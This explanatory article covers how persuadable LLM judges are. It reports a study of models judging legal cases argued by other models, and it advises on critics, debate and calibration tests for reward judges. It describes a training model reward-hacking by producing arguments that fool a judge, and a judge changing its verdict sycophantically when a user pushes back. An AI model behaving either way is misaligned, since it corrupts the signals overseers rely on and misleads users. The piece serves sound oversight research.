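A model in training can easily exploit a judge that rewards skilled advocacy regardless of the merits. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this tendency with 15 legal cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty judge set-ups, some using the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then decided cases after reading two opposing arguments written by different models.

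Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each should win half the time if only the merits matter. For two advocates that win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

A value of 0 means the advocates win equally often, and 0.5 means one always wins. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time. For the large closed models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range was 66% to 79%.

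Some of this influence is legitimate, since a better advocate may raise a legal point that the judge would have missed. When the researchers gave an advocate the arguments from the real case, it beat a copy of itself without them in all eight comparisons, but the effect was small. The study measured neither accuracy nor calibration, because these cases have no agreed right answer.

A judge with low persuadability can still be unreliable. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest persuadability scores, but reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict in 58% of trials, compared with about 50% if each verdict were a coin toss. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11%.

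Suttle and Lillis also tested what is, in effect, a devil's-advocate prompt. They asked each judge for a verdict before it saw any arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's case for the party it had ruled against. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, changed its verdict 11% of the time when the argument came in a new prompt and 55% of the time when the user presented it in reply to the first verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute such increases to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Using two opposed advocates largely avoids this problem because the judge has no single user position to agree with. GPT-5.1 showed no such increase as a judge, so the size of the risk depends on the model.

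### One critic, two advocates or no argument

A designer should start with the judge alone. If it already answers most questions correctly and can't check the arguments, adding two assigned advocates may have no effect or make its judgments worse, as happened with several of the October judges. Showing it only one assigned case is even riskier.

One critic is the better choice when the judge can test specific objections and the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors. The critic should be free to agree, so that its objections are informative. The May results suggest that one message from the critic is enough for a single verdict.

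Two opposed advocates make the most sense when they have evidence that the judge lacks, such as a document they can quote. An opponent is also useful in training, which the May experiments didn't measure. Training a model with rewards will lead it to produce arguments that fool the judge, and DeepMind's results suggest that a critic trained alongside it can keep exposing them. Later rounds of debate might matter more in training than they do for a single verdict.

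Before using any of these as a reward, a designer can test all three on questions with known answers. The judge should state a probability for each answer and see two-sided debates in both orders. The Brier score then shows whether the arguments improved the judge's probabilities, and comparing its probabilities for persuasive and plainly argued wrong answers shows whether it overrates persuasion. The designer has to repeat the test during training, because a judge that scores well at the start may do badly once the model has learned its weaknesses.
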